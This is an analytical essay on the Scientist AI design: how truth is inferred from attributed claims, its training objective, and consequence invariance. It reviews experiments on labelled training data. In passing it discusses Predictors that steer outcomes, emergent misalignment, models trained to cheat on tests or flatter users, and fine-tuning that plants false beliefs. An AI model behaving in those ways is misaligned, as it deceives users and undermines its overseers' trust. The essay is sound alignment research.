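The Google model is more careful than Scientist AI's design in another respect, because it also treats "this page really says so" as a latent variable. The extraction programs often misread pages, and according to Dong and colleagues such errors are far more common than false statements on the pages themselves. When they replaced the probability that a page makes a claim with a single best guess, the model's score for ranking true facts above false ones fell from 0.693 to 0.570, where 1 is perfect. The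 Scientist AI posterior conditions on every record as certain, including the contextualizer's attributions, so this result is some evidence that the shortcut reduces accuracy.

The researchers manually checked a sample of 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. The others failed mostly because the extracted facts were trivial, such as that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. The paper lists none that failed because of false statements. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by trust score.

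These results are encouraging, but they concern easy facts. Many people can look up nationalities and birth dates, and few website owners have a reason to lie about them. Trivial facts also make it possible to cheat. A site's owner could get a high score by publishing a thousand facts nobody disputes, then use that score to make the one claim they want readers to believe look credible. Dong and colleagues propose giving trivial facts less weight.

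Most sources also contain too few claims to be scored individually. The programs extracted only one fact from each of more than a billion pages. Dong and colleagues pooled pages with fewer than five facts into larger groups from the same website, which reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.090 when they started without outside information. Scientist AI would have to do something similar with authors, estimating the reliability of a clinician who has written one blog post largely from how accurate other clinicians' posts have been.

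### Detecting copies

In the Google model, Dong and colleagues assume that sources are independent. They acknowledge that some websites scrape others, and that nobody had scaled copy detection to billions of sources.

The usual clue to copying is a shared mistake. Dong had developed this idea with Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Two careful websites will often agree because both are right, so their agreement on true facts is weak evidence of copying. But if both give the same wrong birthplace, one probably took it from the other.

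In the Obama example, a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Each source has accuracy 0.6 and gives each of the ten wrong answers with probability 0.04. If two sources are independent, both are right with probability 0.36, and both make the same mistake with probability $10 \times 0.04^2 = 0.016$. If one copies the other, these probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4. A shared correct answer therefore favours copying by a factor of only 1.7, while a shared mistake favours it by a factor of 25.

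On a yes-or-no question, the factor for a shared mistake drops to 2.5, because there is only one way to be wrong. Using the detector also requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which is what it was meant to help find out. A system that reads whole documents can use other clues, such as identical phrases, a repeated typing error or the order in which pages appeared. These help detect lazy copying, but they are much less useful when someone has asked a language model to write the same claim in a hundred different styles.

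### Why utterances alone can't tell true from false

Even with perfectly independent sources and unlimited data, these methods face a limit that has nothing to do with copying. It follows from the probability of the data. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability that a claim is true. If every claim has the same prior and each source's error rates are the same for all claims, the probability of all the utterances is

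$$L(\pi, a, b) = \prod_d \Big[\, \pi \prod_i a_i^{u_{id}}(1-a_i)^{1-u_{id}} \;+\; (1-\pi) \prod_i b_i^{u_{id}}(1-b_i)^{1-u_{id}} \Big].$$

The first term in the brackets covers the case where claim $d$ is true, and the other covers the case where it is false. Now replace $\pi$ with $1-\pi$ and exchange $a_i$ with $b_i$ for every source. The two terms change places, and the sum stays the same:

$$L(\pi, a, b) = L(1-\pi, b, a).$$

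So every account of who is reliable has a mirror image that reverses the truth of every claim and fits the utterances equally well. For the supplement, the mirror image has a prior of 0.7 and a clinician who recommends it with probability 0.2 if it works and 0.9 if it doesn't. The posterior for X is then 0.32 instead of 0.68. This clinician would have to be very well informed about whether the supplement works and lie about it, but the utterances don't rule her out.

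More utterances don't help, since the equation holds for any number of them. A Bayesian who starts out giving both accounts equal weight will always average 0.68 and 0.32 and answer 0.5. The alternating method settles on one of the two accounts, depending on where it starts. Dong and colleagues start every source at an accuracy of 0.8, which in effect assumes that websites are mostly right.

They also say that the web's redundancy helps break the symmetry between trusting sources and trusting facts. This works when there are many ways to be wrong. If independent people name the same birthplace out of eleven possibilities, they are probably right, because their wrong answers would have varied. If the only possible answers are yes and no, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, so agreement fits a crowd of liars as well as a crowd of honest people. Scientist AI's variables are all true-or-false,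 though it could recover some of this benefit by recognizing that a person has only one birthplace.

Logical consistency also rules out some mirror images. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. Reversing all three makes "A and B" true while A is false, which is a contradiction. A system that enforces logical consistency can't reverse every claim at once, but it can still reverse an isolated claim such as X if it also reverses the sources' error rates for that claim.

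*Anchors* break the tie much more firmly. An anchor is a record whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's say-so, such as a measurement or a checked proof. Suppose measurements show that ten medical claims are true, and the clinician asserted nine of them. The ordinary account of her makes each assertion 4.5 times as probable as the mirror image does, and makes the one omission an eighth as probable. Together, the ten checks favour the ordinary account by about 95,000 to 1. Dong and colleagues anchored the ungrouped model by setting its starting accuracies from Freebase, a public database of facts, and its average squared error fell from 0.105 to 0.054. But the labels they used for scoring also came largely from Freebase, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of anchoring.

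Anchors help with unchecked claims only if a source's error rates carry over to them. The clinician may be accurate about drug doses but unreliable about supplements, or she may have a share in the company. If the system lets her error rates differ freely between subjects, the mirror image comes back in every subject that has no anchors of its own. If it forces them to be equal, it will treat experts as reliable even outside their field. A reasonable compromise is to let the error rates differ but use a prior that favors similar rates, with the strength of the prior determining how similar they tend to be.

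The prior can also break the tie by itself, by assuming that people mostly say what they believe and that their beliefs are mostly better than chance. Most of us would accept this about people in general, but it is an assumption about the world, and Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favours causal models with short descriptions. Such a prior may favour honesty indirectly. If clinicians systematically assert the opposite of the truth, the model has to include their reason for doing so and how they first find out the truth, which makes its description longer. Vendors have an obvious motive to lie, though, so modelling them as liars adds very little length. Bengio and colleagues don't work out how strongly a short-description prior would favour honest sources.

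### Do facts explain what people say?

The forced latent variable "X is true" is useful only if it helps to explain the utterances. Bengio and colleagues assume that it usually will. Their untested assumption, called "factual latent dominance", is that with enough data, the causal models with the highest posterior probability will typically give a central role to facts about the world, where a fact is anything other than a communication act.

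Their main argument is that the state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, which in turn cause what they write, so a model that includes the facts should predict the writing better than one that takes the writing as given. A single fact can also explain utterances in many places and languages. Facts also constrain one another, so settling one limits what the others can be, whereas two people can make contradictory statements.

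Posts about an earthquake illustrate this argument. Thousands of people in one region post about shaking within the same minute, in several languages, before they could have read one another's posts. A model that includes an earthquake explains all the posts and the seismometer readings, whereas a model in which people copied each other would also need to include a way for them to do it so fast.

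People were writing that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon before anyone had gone there to look, so the view from the Moon can't have caused them to write it. They were repeating what they had read, and the truth of the claim explains almost nothing about why they made it.

These cases can be hard to distinguish by the pattern of agreement alone. Suppose 20 clinicians all recommend the supplement. In one model they judge it independently, with the error rates used earlier; in the other, the first judges for herself and each of the rest repeats her recommendation with probability 0.95. Unanimous agreement is about four times as probable under the repetition model. If two of the rest don't recommend the supplement, both models predict the result about equally well. Yet the probability of X is nearly 1 under the independent model but 0.66 under the repetition model, because only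 one clinician formed a judgement. A Bayesian who began with equal confidence in the two models and saw all 20 agree would give X a probability of 0.72.

Bengio and colleagues compare the factual model with a weak alternative that treats communication acts as primitive. A stronger alternative lets communication acts cause other communication acts. On a topic where people mostly repeat one another, the system will often favour this model, and it should. The design still requires the variable "X is true", but after the first few sources, further repetition should hardly change its probability, provided that the system notices the repetition. A million pages on such a topic may therefore leave the system almost as uncertain as it was at the start.

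The assumption also has a gap in what it counts as a "fact". Bengio and colleagues include people's mental states among the properties of the world, so "vendors earn money from this supplement" is a fact in their sense, and so is "people in this movement distrust scientists". On many contested topics, facts of this kind may explain the utterances very well, whether or not X is true. The assumption would then be correct but wouldn't help anyone find out whether X is true. The design needs the narrower assumption that the truth of a claim usually helps to explain why people assert it. That seems very plausible for claims about earthquakes and drug doses, but much less so for a story about a medieval king that every later chronicler took from one book.

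Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the system's proposed explanations and checking whether its answers about a claim are consistent with its answers about what people say. A system could pass both checks and still mistake repetition for evidence. A more demanding test would use popular beliefs that someone has since tested by measurement. Developers would remove the measurements and every mention of them from the training data, leave in the decades of text repeating the beliefs, and ask the system how probable each belief is. For the Great Wall claim, a good answer would be close to the prior, however many times people have repeated the claim.

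## Training and querying a model on attributed claims

With one claim and three authors, the posterior is easy to work out by hand. Scientist AI would have billions of records and a vast number of unobserved statements that might explain them. The exact calculation sums over every combination of truth values for those statements. Each extra statement doubles the number of combinations, so fifty statements give more than a quadrillion.

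The design approximates this sum with two trained components. The Predictor takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the posterior probability of $y$ given $x$. The Explainer writes a short list of unobserved statements that might bear on $y$, and the sum covers only those. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation rather than a source of truth, because only the Predictor judges how probable the listed statements are. Nearly everything described below is still at the planning stage.

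### One record in training

The record of the clinician's blog post is that she wrote, on a certain date, that the supplement prevents migraine. The Explainer lists statements that might account for the post. The list must include her claim itself, in factual syntax: "The supplement prevents migraine." Suppose it also includes the statement that she has a motive to recommend the supplement whether or not it works.

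The Predictor estimates how probable each combination of these two statements is, and how probable the post would be in each case. Before it has learned anything from the post, the numbers used earlier for the clinician give this:

| Supplement works | Motive | Probability of this case | Probability of the post in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Yes | No | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
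| No | Yes | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| No | No | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.41, the probability that the Predictor gives to the post. Since she wrote it, training adjusts the Predictor to raise this probability. Training can make the Predictor give a higher probability to the supplement working or to her having a motive, or it can change the Predictor's estimates of how she behaves in each case. Other records about her and the supplement limit how far each of these can move. With a longer list, the system would draw truth values at random from the Predictor's probabilities instead of going through every row.

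The Explainer also learns, but Bengio and colleagues don't give an update rule for it. Presumably training would make it more likely to propose statements that helped predict the record.

The rule that the list must include the claim itself matters most for subjects without anchors. Suppose developers trained the Predictor only to give high probability to the records in the dataset, with no Explainer. No record about the supplement is in factual syntax, so changing the Predictor's answer to "The supplement prevents migraine" from 0.01 to 0.99 would not change the training loss. Training on other records would still move the answer, but only as a side effect of using one network for every question.

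Once the claim is on the list, the answer does affect the loss. Let $q$ be the probability that the supplement works, and let $r$ be the clinician's post. Then

$$Q(r) = 0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.3$, a small increase in $q$ lowers the loss, $-\log Q(r)$, at a rate of 0.7/0.41, or about 1.7. For a vendor's page the rate is only about 0.05, because a vendor would praise the supplement almost regardless of whether the claim is true. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025) lists this extra training signal for "rarely or never observed claims" as a main benefit of latent variables.

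If the Predictor gives an author the same probability of writing a claim whether or not the claim is true, the rate is zero. The rule therefore ensures that training covers the question of whether the supplement works, but it can't make the posts informative about the answer.

### Why the target is the posterior

The loss in the last example keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1, which is a serious flaw. Applying Bayes' rule to the clinician's post once takes the probability from 0.3 to 0.66. Applying it again on a second pass through the data gives 0.90, and a third pass gives 0.98, as if three clinicians had written independently. Developers who simply maximized the probability of the text could end up with a Predictor that was certain about the supplement because of one blog post.

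Bengio and colleagues therefore require a different objective $J$, which is zero only when every answer equals the posterior on a fixed dataset $D_n$:

$$J(Q) = 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad Q(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n) \text{ for every query } (x, y).$$

Here $P_0$ is the prior. If the clinician's post were the only evidence, the target would be 0.66, and further training should leave it there. The authors say training should work by removing inconsistencies among the Predictor's probabilities, but they don't give a formula for $J$. As an early implementation, they cite 2022 work on *generative flow networks*, which learn to produce each candidate explanation with probability proportional to a given score. That work used them to learn causal graphs, a much narrower task than modeling all of human writing.

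They call the posterior "honest" because the prior and the data determine it completely, so it can't be chosen for its effect on the reader. Such an answer can still be wrong, for instance when the data are poor.

### One query, answered twice

To ask the Predictor about the supplement, a user has to submit a statement, such as "The supplement prevents migraine", and can add a context, such as the patient's age. The user can't ask "What prevents migraine?", because that question is neither true nor false. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier queries.

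It can answer directly, in a single run of the network. Bengio and colleagues compare this to "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, and warn that such answers may contradict one another. For the slower "System 2" answer, the Explainer proposes relevant statements, the system samples truth values $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for them from the Predictor, and it averages the results:

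$$Q(X) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(X \mid z_k).$$

Suppose the Explainer proposes "The supplement's main ingredient prevents migraine", and the Predictor gives this claim a probability of 0.75. If the claim is true, the probability that the supplement works is 0.9 rather than 1, because the dose might be too low. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.02. Averaged over enough samples, the probability that the supplement works comes to 0.68. If the Predictor's direct answer was 0.8, at least one of its numbers must be wrong.

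The Scientist AI objective should remove such gaps, though nobody has shown that it does. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measured them in seven current language models without that training. In one group of test items, a model saw several sources' track records and their reports on a claim. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability that the claim was true, the probability that one of the sources was careful, and the probabilities that the claim was true if that source was careful and if it was careless.

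Across 90 items of this and other kinds, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its averaged answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions. So the best ordinary models already come close to this kind of consistency, at least on short problems where the experimenter supplies the explanation to average over, whereas an Explainer would have to find it.

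The slower answer, which averages over possible explanations, was not always better than the direct one. Where Gemini's two answers differed widely, the slower one was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller mean error, and DeepSeek's mistakes came mainly from misjudging the hidden explanation. Averaging helps only if the model judges the explanations better than it judges the original question. Every model made larger errors where its two answers disagreed more, so a large gap is a useful warning even when the right answer is unknown.

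Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program, which Bengio and colleagues call the *scaffold*, queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction".

### Asking what is true and asking what someone would say

The same Predictor also answers queries about what people say. Suppose a user asks whether the supplement works, whether another clinician would recommend it, and whether another vendor would say that it works. Suppose also that a trial then finds no effect, and that the clinician and the vendor haven't heard about it. The earlier error rates give these answers:

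| Query | Before the trial | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The supplement prevents migraine. | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Another clinician would recommend it. | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Another vendor would say that it works. | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The trial settles the first question but hardly affects the prediction about the vendor. Before the trial, the first two answers happen to match, so you can't tell from the number alone which question the Predictor has answered.

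Bengio and colleagues go further and claim that a good Predictor can reproduce an ordinary language model's next-token predictions. Suppose a vendor's page begins "This supplement". For each token that might come next, we can form a statement that is true if the page continues with that token. This statement covers every possible way of finishing the page after the token. The Predictor's probabilities for all these statements, given the opening words, make up the distribution that a language model would produce:

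$$p(t \mid \text{opening}) = Q(\text{the page continues with } t \mid \text{the page begins with the opening}).$$

A short program could write a complete sales page in a vendor's voice by repeatedly picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the text and querying the Predictor again. Anyone with unrestricted access could therefore turn a good Predictor back into a chatbot, able to imitate every character that an ordinary model can. The safety of its answers depends on which questions people ask it.

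The authors argue that contextualization doesn't reduce the system's capability, because attribution adds information to the text and removes none. This holds only if the records keep the original wording, since paraphrasing posts would lose details needed to predict the next token. The authors also say that a Predictor that succeeds at its training objective must retain a language model's knowledge, given the same data and computation. This doesn't show that the same computation is enough for the Predictor to succeed, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether current training methods achieve this.

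### Training that ignores consequences

The posterior has no preferences about the future, but real training will stop before the Predictor matches it exactly. Consequence invariance is meant to keep training from favouring goals as the Predictor approaches the posterior. In its plain form, it requires that what happens when people use the answers has no effect on the objective, the updates or the choice of which saved version to keep.

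Suppose developers publish supply forecasts from two versions of the Predictor and keep the more accurate version. If one version confidently forecasts a shortage of the supplement, people may rush to buy the supplement and cause the shortage. The developers would then be selecting for the ability to make forecasts come true. Consequence invariance rules out this kind of selection. It also prohibits a company from dropping a version because customers disliked its answers, though that restriction may be hard to enforce.

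The Predictor still has to predict the effects of its own answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that during training it would face only hypothetical questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer, and that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

Some forecasts also have more than one right answer. Suppose a shortage has a 10% chance of happening if the published forecast is below 50%, because few people worry, and a 90% chance if the forecast is higher. Then forecasts of 10% and 90% would both be correct once published. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that "commits the least about the future", but 10% and 90% are equally strong predictions. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted harm, which here would be 10%.

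They also define consequence invariance mathematically, using relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a coin that nobody has tossed yet. Training is consequence-invariant if applying the same relabelling to a Predictor's answers before and after an update never changes how likely that update is. They prove that such relabelling does not affect the posterior, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the dataset, and the relabelling preserves both.

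This symmetry still allows some kinds of steering. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down a line, partly in response to the Predictor's forecasts. A Predictor with left-right symmetry can't steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 in the same way. It can steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. According to the paper, the property is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and the exact relation between the plain rule and the mathematical definition needs more work.

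They suggest one way to follow the plain rule. Training would first fit the Predictor's explanations of past records, then use those explanations to train its forecasts, without letting forecasting errors change the explanations. They haven't worked out whether this also satisfies the mathematical definition.

### What each requirement does for safety

If training reached the posterior exactly, the safety case would depend mostly on the choice of target. The deployed system would then be as safe as the posterior with the guardrail applied. The authors have to assume that this is safe enough, because many answers that each pass the guardrail could together cause serious harm.

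Consequence invariance is meant for the Predictors that training produces before that point. The paper's central theorem covers these Predictors if there is a limit on how far training can inflate the share of dangerous ones. Given that limit, the proof is simple algebra and uses neither the target nor consequence invariance. The authors expect the limit to be low because, under consequence invariance, training never receives a signal that points toward harmful outcomes. This is a good reason but not a conclusive one, since dangerous Predictors might share some feature that training favours for another reason, such as a particular pattern in their errors.

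### Why the Predictor starts from random weights

Bengio and colleagues rule out starting with an existing language model for the Predictor, although this could save LawZero a great deal of work. Their safety guarantees assume that the Predictor learns what statements mean from a large contextualized dataset. A pretrained model has learned from raw text, where "The supplement prevents migraine" is usually something a vendor wrote. Further training might teach it the new format without removing that older reading.

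The starting point also matters because the theorem's bound depends on how common dangerous Predictors are among networks at initialization. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialized network is very unlikely to have a persistent goal, since pursuing one takes many coordinated choices. That argument doesn't apply to a network that has already been trained for months to imitate people with goals.

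Bengio and colleagues say that training a pretrained model with their objective on contextualized data could provide evidence that the approach makes a model safer and more accurate in its reasoning than the alternatives do. A good result would show that the method improves an ordinary model, but it would not test the guarantees for a Predictor trained from scratch. A bad result would be harder to interpret, because either the method or habits left over from pretraining could have caused it.

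## Whether trained networks respect labels on their data

The Predictor has to distinguish "the clinician wrote that the supplement prevents migraine" from "the supplement prevents migraine", even in subjects where it has never seen a verified fact. Bengio and colleagues note that the wording of a factual statement can't determine its meaning, which the Predictor has to learn from the wider pattern of evidence in the contextualized data. Whether a network will learn to do this is still untested, since LawZero does not appear to have published any experiment on a network trained on such data.

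Other researchers have put many kinds of label on training text, including tags for reliable sources, web addresses and warnings that a document is false. Nearly all of them worked with ordinary language models, and often they only *fine-tuned* one, which means they trained an existing model a little further on a small set of new text. We can still learn a good deal from their results about when a network uses a label and when it ignores one.

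### When ignoring a label costs nothing

Suppose the training data contain 90 vendor pages saying that the supplement works and 10 hospital pages saying that it doesn't, each labelled with its source. A network that ignores the labels does best by predicting "works" with probability 0.9 every time. Its average loss on that word is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.33.$$

A network that reads the labels can bring this loss close to zero, so training pushes the network to read them.

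Now suppose all 100 pages say the supplement works. Both networks can reach zero loss. Training no longer distinguishes a network that has learned "vendors and hospitals say it works" from one that has learned only "it works". The network's answer to an unlabelled question then depends on how it happens to generalize.

The Explainer's forced latent variable would add another source of pressure, but none of the experiments below includes one.

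### Tags that a model learned to trust

A network can learn from the data alone which sources deserve trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Their training text contained definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name, and separate questions and answers about the aliases. One tag appeared only with correct definitions and another only with wrong ones. If a definition with the first tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Both tags were random strings, so the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model could learn which one to trust only by comparing the definitions with answers in other documents.

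The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards it answered questions about a new alias more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, so it had learned the text with the unreliable tag too, but made less use of it when answering questions.

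The model still made some use of the wrong definitions, even though their tag indicated that they were unreliable. In the first stage, it answered slightly worse with them than with no definitions at all.

A trusted tag could also outweigh the evidence. In a variation where the tags were imperfect but still right most of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions under the trusted tag more than correct definitions under the distrusted one, even though it had also been trained on answers that exposed the errors. A contextualizer that wrongly puts a claim in factual syntax would create the same situation.

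On direct questions about the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag, and this result remains unexplained.

This experiment comes fairly close to what the Predictor must learn about sources. The effect also appeared in models trained from scratch, and among the Pythia models it became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. But in the first stage, every definition came with questions that showed whether it was right. Most claims in a contextualized dataset have no such check, so the network would have to generalize from the few that do.

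### Web addresses in front of web pages

Source labels can help a network that starts from random weights, as the Predictor would. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web address before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left the addresses out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average across ten standard tests as a model trained on 240 billion tokens without addresses.

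The addresses also changed how the finished model answered. The researchers put the address of a website in front of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and elementary science (OpenBookQA):

| Website named before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9% | 52.4% |

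Without an address, the model scored much closer to its 4chan result than to its Fact Monster result. So it could answer more questions correctly than it did by default, and it seems to have answered unlabelled questions with roughly what would appear on an average web page. Factual syntax has to improve on this default, and it has to work differently from Fact Monster's address, which improved the answers by naming a better-informed kind of speaker.

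When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses on for all of training, the model did worse than an ordinary one when the address was missing. It scored 61.5 against 66.7 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short text. A factual query puts the Predictor in a similar position, since nearly every record it trains on names a source and the query names none. The forced latent variable is supposed to train it on the unattributed form, and the HellaSwag result suggests it will need a lot of that training.

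Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled addresses that the labels help mainly by showing which documents come from the same source. If that holds for contextualized data, developers should focus more on giving each source one consistent identifier than on describing it in detail. The meaning of the names also affects the model somewhat, since invented addresses that suited a test's subject slightly improved its scores.

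Labels can also make a network worse at inferring things from the text itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on strings of symbols generated by sets of rules called artificial grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. Presumably a network that can get these properties from the label gets less practice at inferring them from the text. The Predictor would need that skill for an anonymous post or a page whose author has lied about who they are, and it may have only a few lines to go on.

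All these labels describe where a text comes from. *It's All Training* (2026) covers labels that describe confidence, using small models trained on synthetic text in which symbols flag claims as confident or uncertain. In three of the four models, outputs with mostly confident symbols were more accurate than those with mostly uncertain ones. In a 350-million-parameter model, 35% of the claims in the mostly confident outputs held up when checked, compared with 25% in the mostly uncertain ones. In a 600-million-parameter model, the figures were 44% and 40%. So small networks can learn to use a written marker that tracks accuracy to some extent. But the symbols flagged the model's own claims rather than anyone else's, and most claims in the confident outputs still failed the check.

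### Labels that contain a bad habit

A label should also limit the effect of the text that follows it. Training on a vendor's sales page should teach the Predictor how vendors write without making it write like a vendor everywhere.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and all capitals. The model picked up both habits and kept them on unrelated questions. When the researchers instead put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals.

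Another of their experiments is closer to the split between communication acts and factual syntax. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When neither half was labelled, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When only the Spanish half carried the instruction, the model reliably answered unlabelled questions in French, so the unlabelled text set the default. Developers of Scientist AI hope for the same division between what people say and what is true, but the text that should set the default in their case is only a tiny part of the data.

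Inoculation also limited a more dangerous trait, *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can become malicious on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, which prevented most of the spread for three datasets. The wording had to describe the trait, and a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but no errors in it had no such effect.

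Their explanation resembles how Scientist AI is supposed to explain a post by reference to who wrote it. If the label already leads the model to expect Spanish, training on the example does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the same technique on several small models, with habits such as writing code that cheats on tests or agreeing with a user's wrong answer. In four of five cases, the more strongly an instruction brought out the habit before training, the better it contained the habit afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, none of the instructions brought out the habit beforehand, so they could not be usefully compared.

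For contextualized data, this suggests that the label "a supplement vendor wrote on its product page" will work quite well at keeping sales talk from spreading to text without the label, because it makes sales talk likely. A vague label such as "a user posted" would work much less well. The technique can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the experiment on agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

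A Predictor that starts from random weights will not know at first what any label means, so the labels can't yet limit what it absorbs from the text they mark. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after the model had learned it. Later training may undo what the Predictor absorbs in this early period, but these experiments can't show whether it does, because they all began with models that already understood the instructions.

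Confining a behavior to a label also doesn't remove it. Inoculated models could still show broad misalignment when given the system prompt "You write insecure code", which the researchers had never used in training. The Scientist AI design accepts in principle that the behavior remains, but a query may get the answer a vendor would give merely by resembling the label on a vendor's statements.

### Documents marked as false

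Facts have proved harder to contain than styles of speech. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents supporting a single false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model then used such claims in practical tasks and calculations, and defended most of them against a second model that argued the opposite.

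The researchers then repeated the training with a warning at the top of every invented document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. The warnings weakened the effect of training for blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference for plausible ones. Training on the documents changed the model's answers even though it easily recognized them as false when the researchers asked directly whether they were trustworthy.

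The model also absorbed the claim about equally well whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Using a larger model doesn't seem to help either. Larger models absorbed false claims at least as readily as smaller ones in tests without warnings on models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

These are the most discouraging results for the proposal, but their data differs from a contextualized dataset in an important way. Every document about the cakes carried the same warning and supported the same claim, so, as with the 100 unanimous pages, a network could ignore the labels without predicting any worse. A contextualized dataset would include plenty of people who say they bake at 350 °F. But it would also include mistakes that nearly every source repeats, and a network might well absorb those despite perfect attribution.

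Slocum and colleagues did find a label that worked. They replaced the documents with chats and began each one with an instruction that listed the false facts, said that they were false, and told the model to pretend otherwise. Without the instruction, the trained model no longer asserted the false claims. They suggest that training changed the part of the model that plays roles and left its usual answers unchanged. Putting the same kind of instruction before ordinary documents reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

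A communication act, which names a speaker, is like an instruction to pretend in that both give a reason for the words to appear, whereas the warning only marks them as false. But the role-play explanation depends on the model already having a usual, truthful way of answering to fall back on. Llama had acquired one during its training as an assistant, while the Predictor would have to develop one from the same data whose influence the labels are supposed to limit.

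Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, made the label much more informative. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on documents about thousands of different false facts. They put a "facts" tag before each document, stating the false fact the document supported. Because the facts varied between documents, the tag was the best available guide to what each document would say, and a network that ignored it would predict badly.

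The researchers then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from in 9% of its answers. After training on 100 facts, the figure was 65%, and after 10,000 facts it was 86%, a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. When users pushed back, the model backed down more often than models trained on a single false fact did. It was also less consistent on facts from public datasets than on facts from the generator that produced its training data.

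The most useful result for Scientist AI is that, after training on thousands of labelled falsehoods, the model still rated real things as real and places like Hogwarts as fictional nearly as well as the original model did. Models trained on one false fact without a tag did worse. This is some evidence that falsehoods do less harm when they carry an informative label. The labels may not be the only cause, because Sutradhar and Roger also trained the model to reproduce its original answers to ordinary questions without a tag.

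In the experiment, the model learned to treat anything in the "facts" tag as true. The Predictor might likewise learn that anything in factual syntax is true, because every verified record in its data is true, and then give a high probability to any hypothesis someone submits. Its training objective should prevent this, because "the supplement works" and "the supplement doesn't work" are both in factual syntax and their probabilities must add up to 1. Developers can easily check for this problem by submitting pairs of opposite statements.

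### Facts that bring out a speaker

A prompt can make a language model speak as somebody without naming them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions and answers about a historical figure's life, written in the first person and with no name. The more of these the prompt included, the more often the model took on the figure's identity. It also did so every time when a prompt described the figure, and 98% of the time after fine-tuning on 300 answers in the figure's voice.

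They also tested whether the model adopted the figure's mistaken beliefs, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. When they made the fine-tuned model assert such claims and then told it that many experts disagree, it stood by 14% of them. When they asked it questions whose answers depended on a claim, it reasoned from the claim about 35% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trains the model on reflections about itself written in character, raised these figures to 62% and 70%. It also produced a larger measured shift in the network's internal activity.

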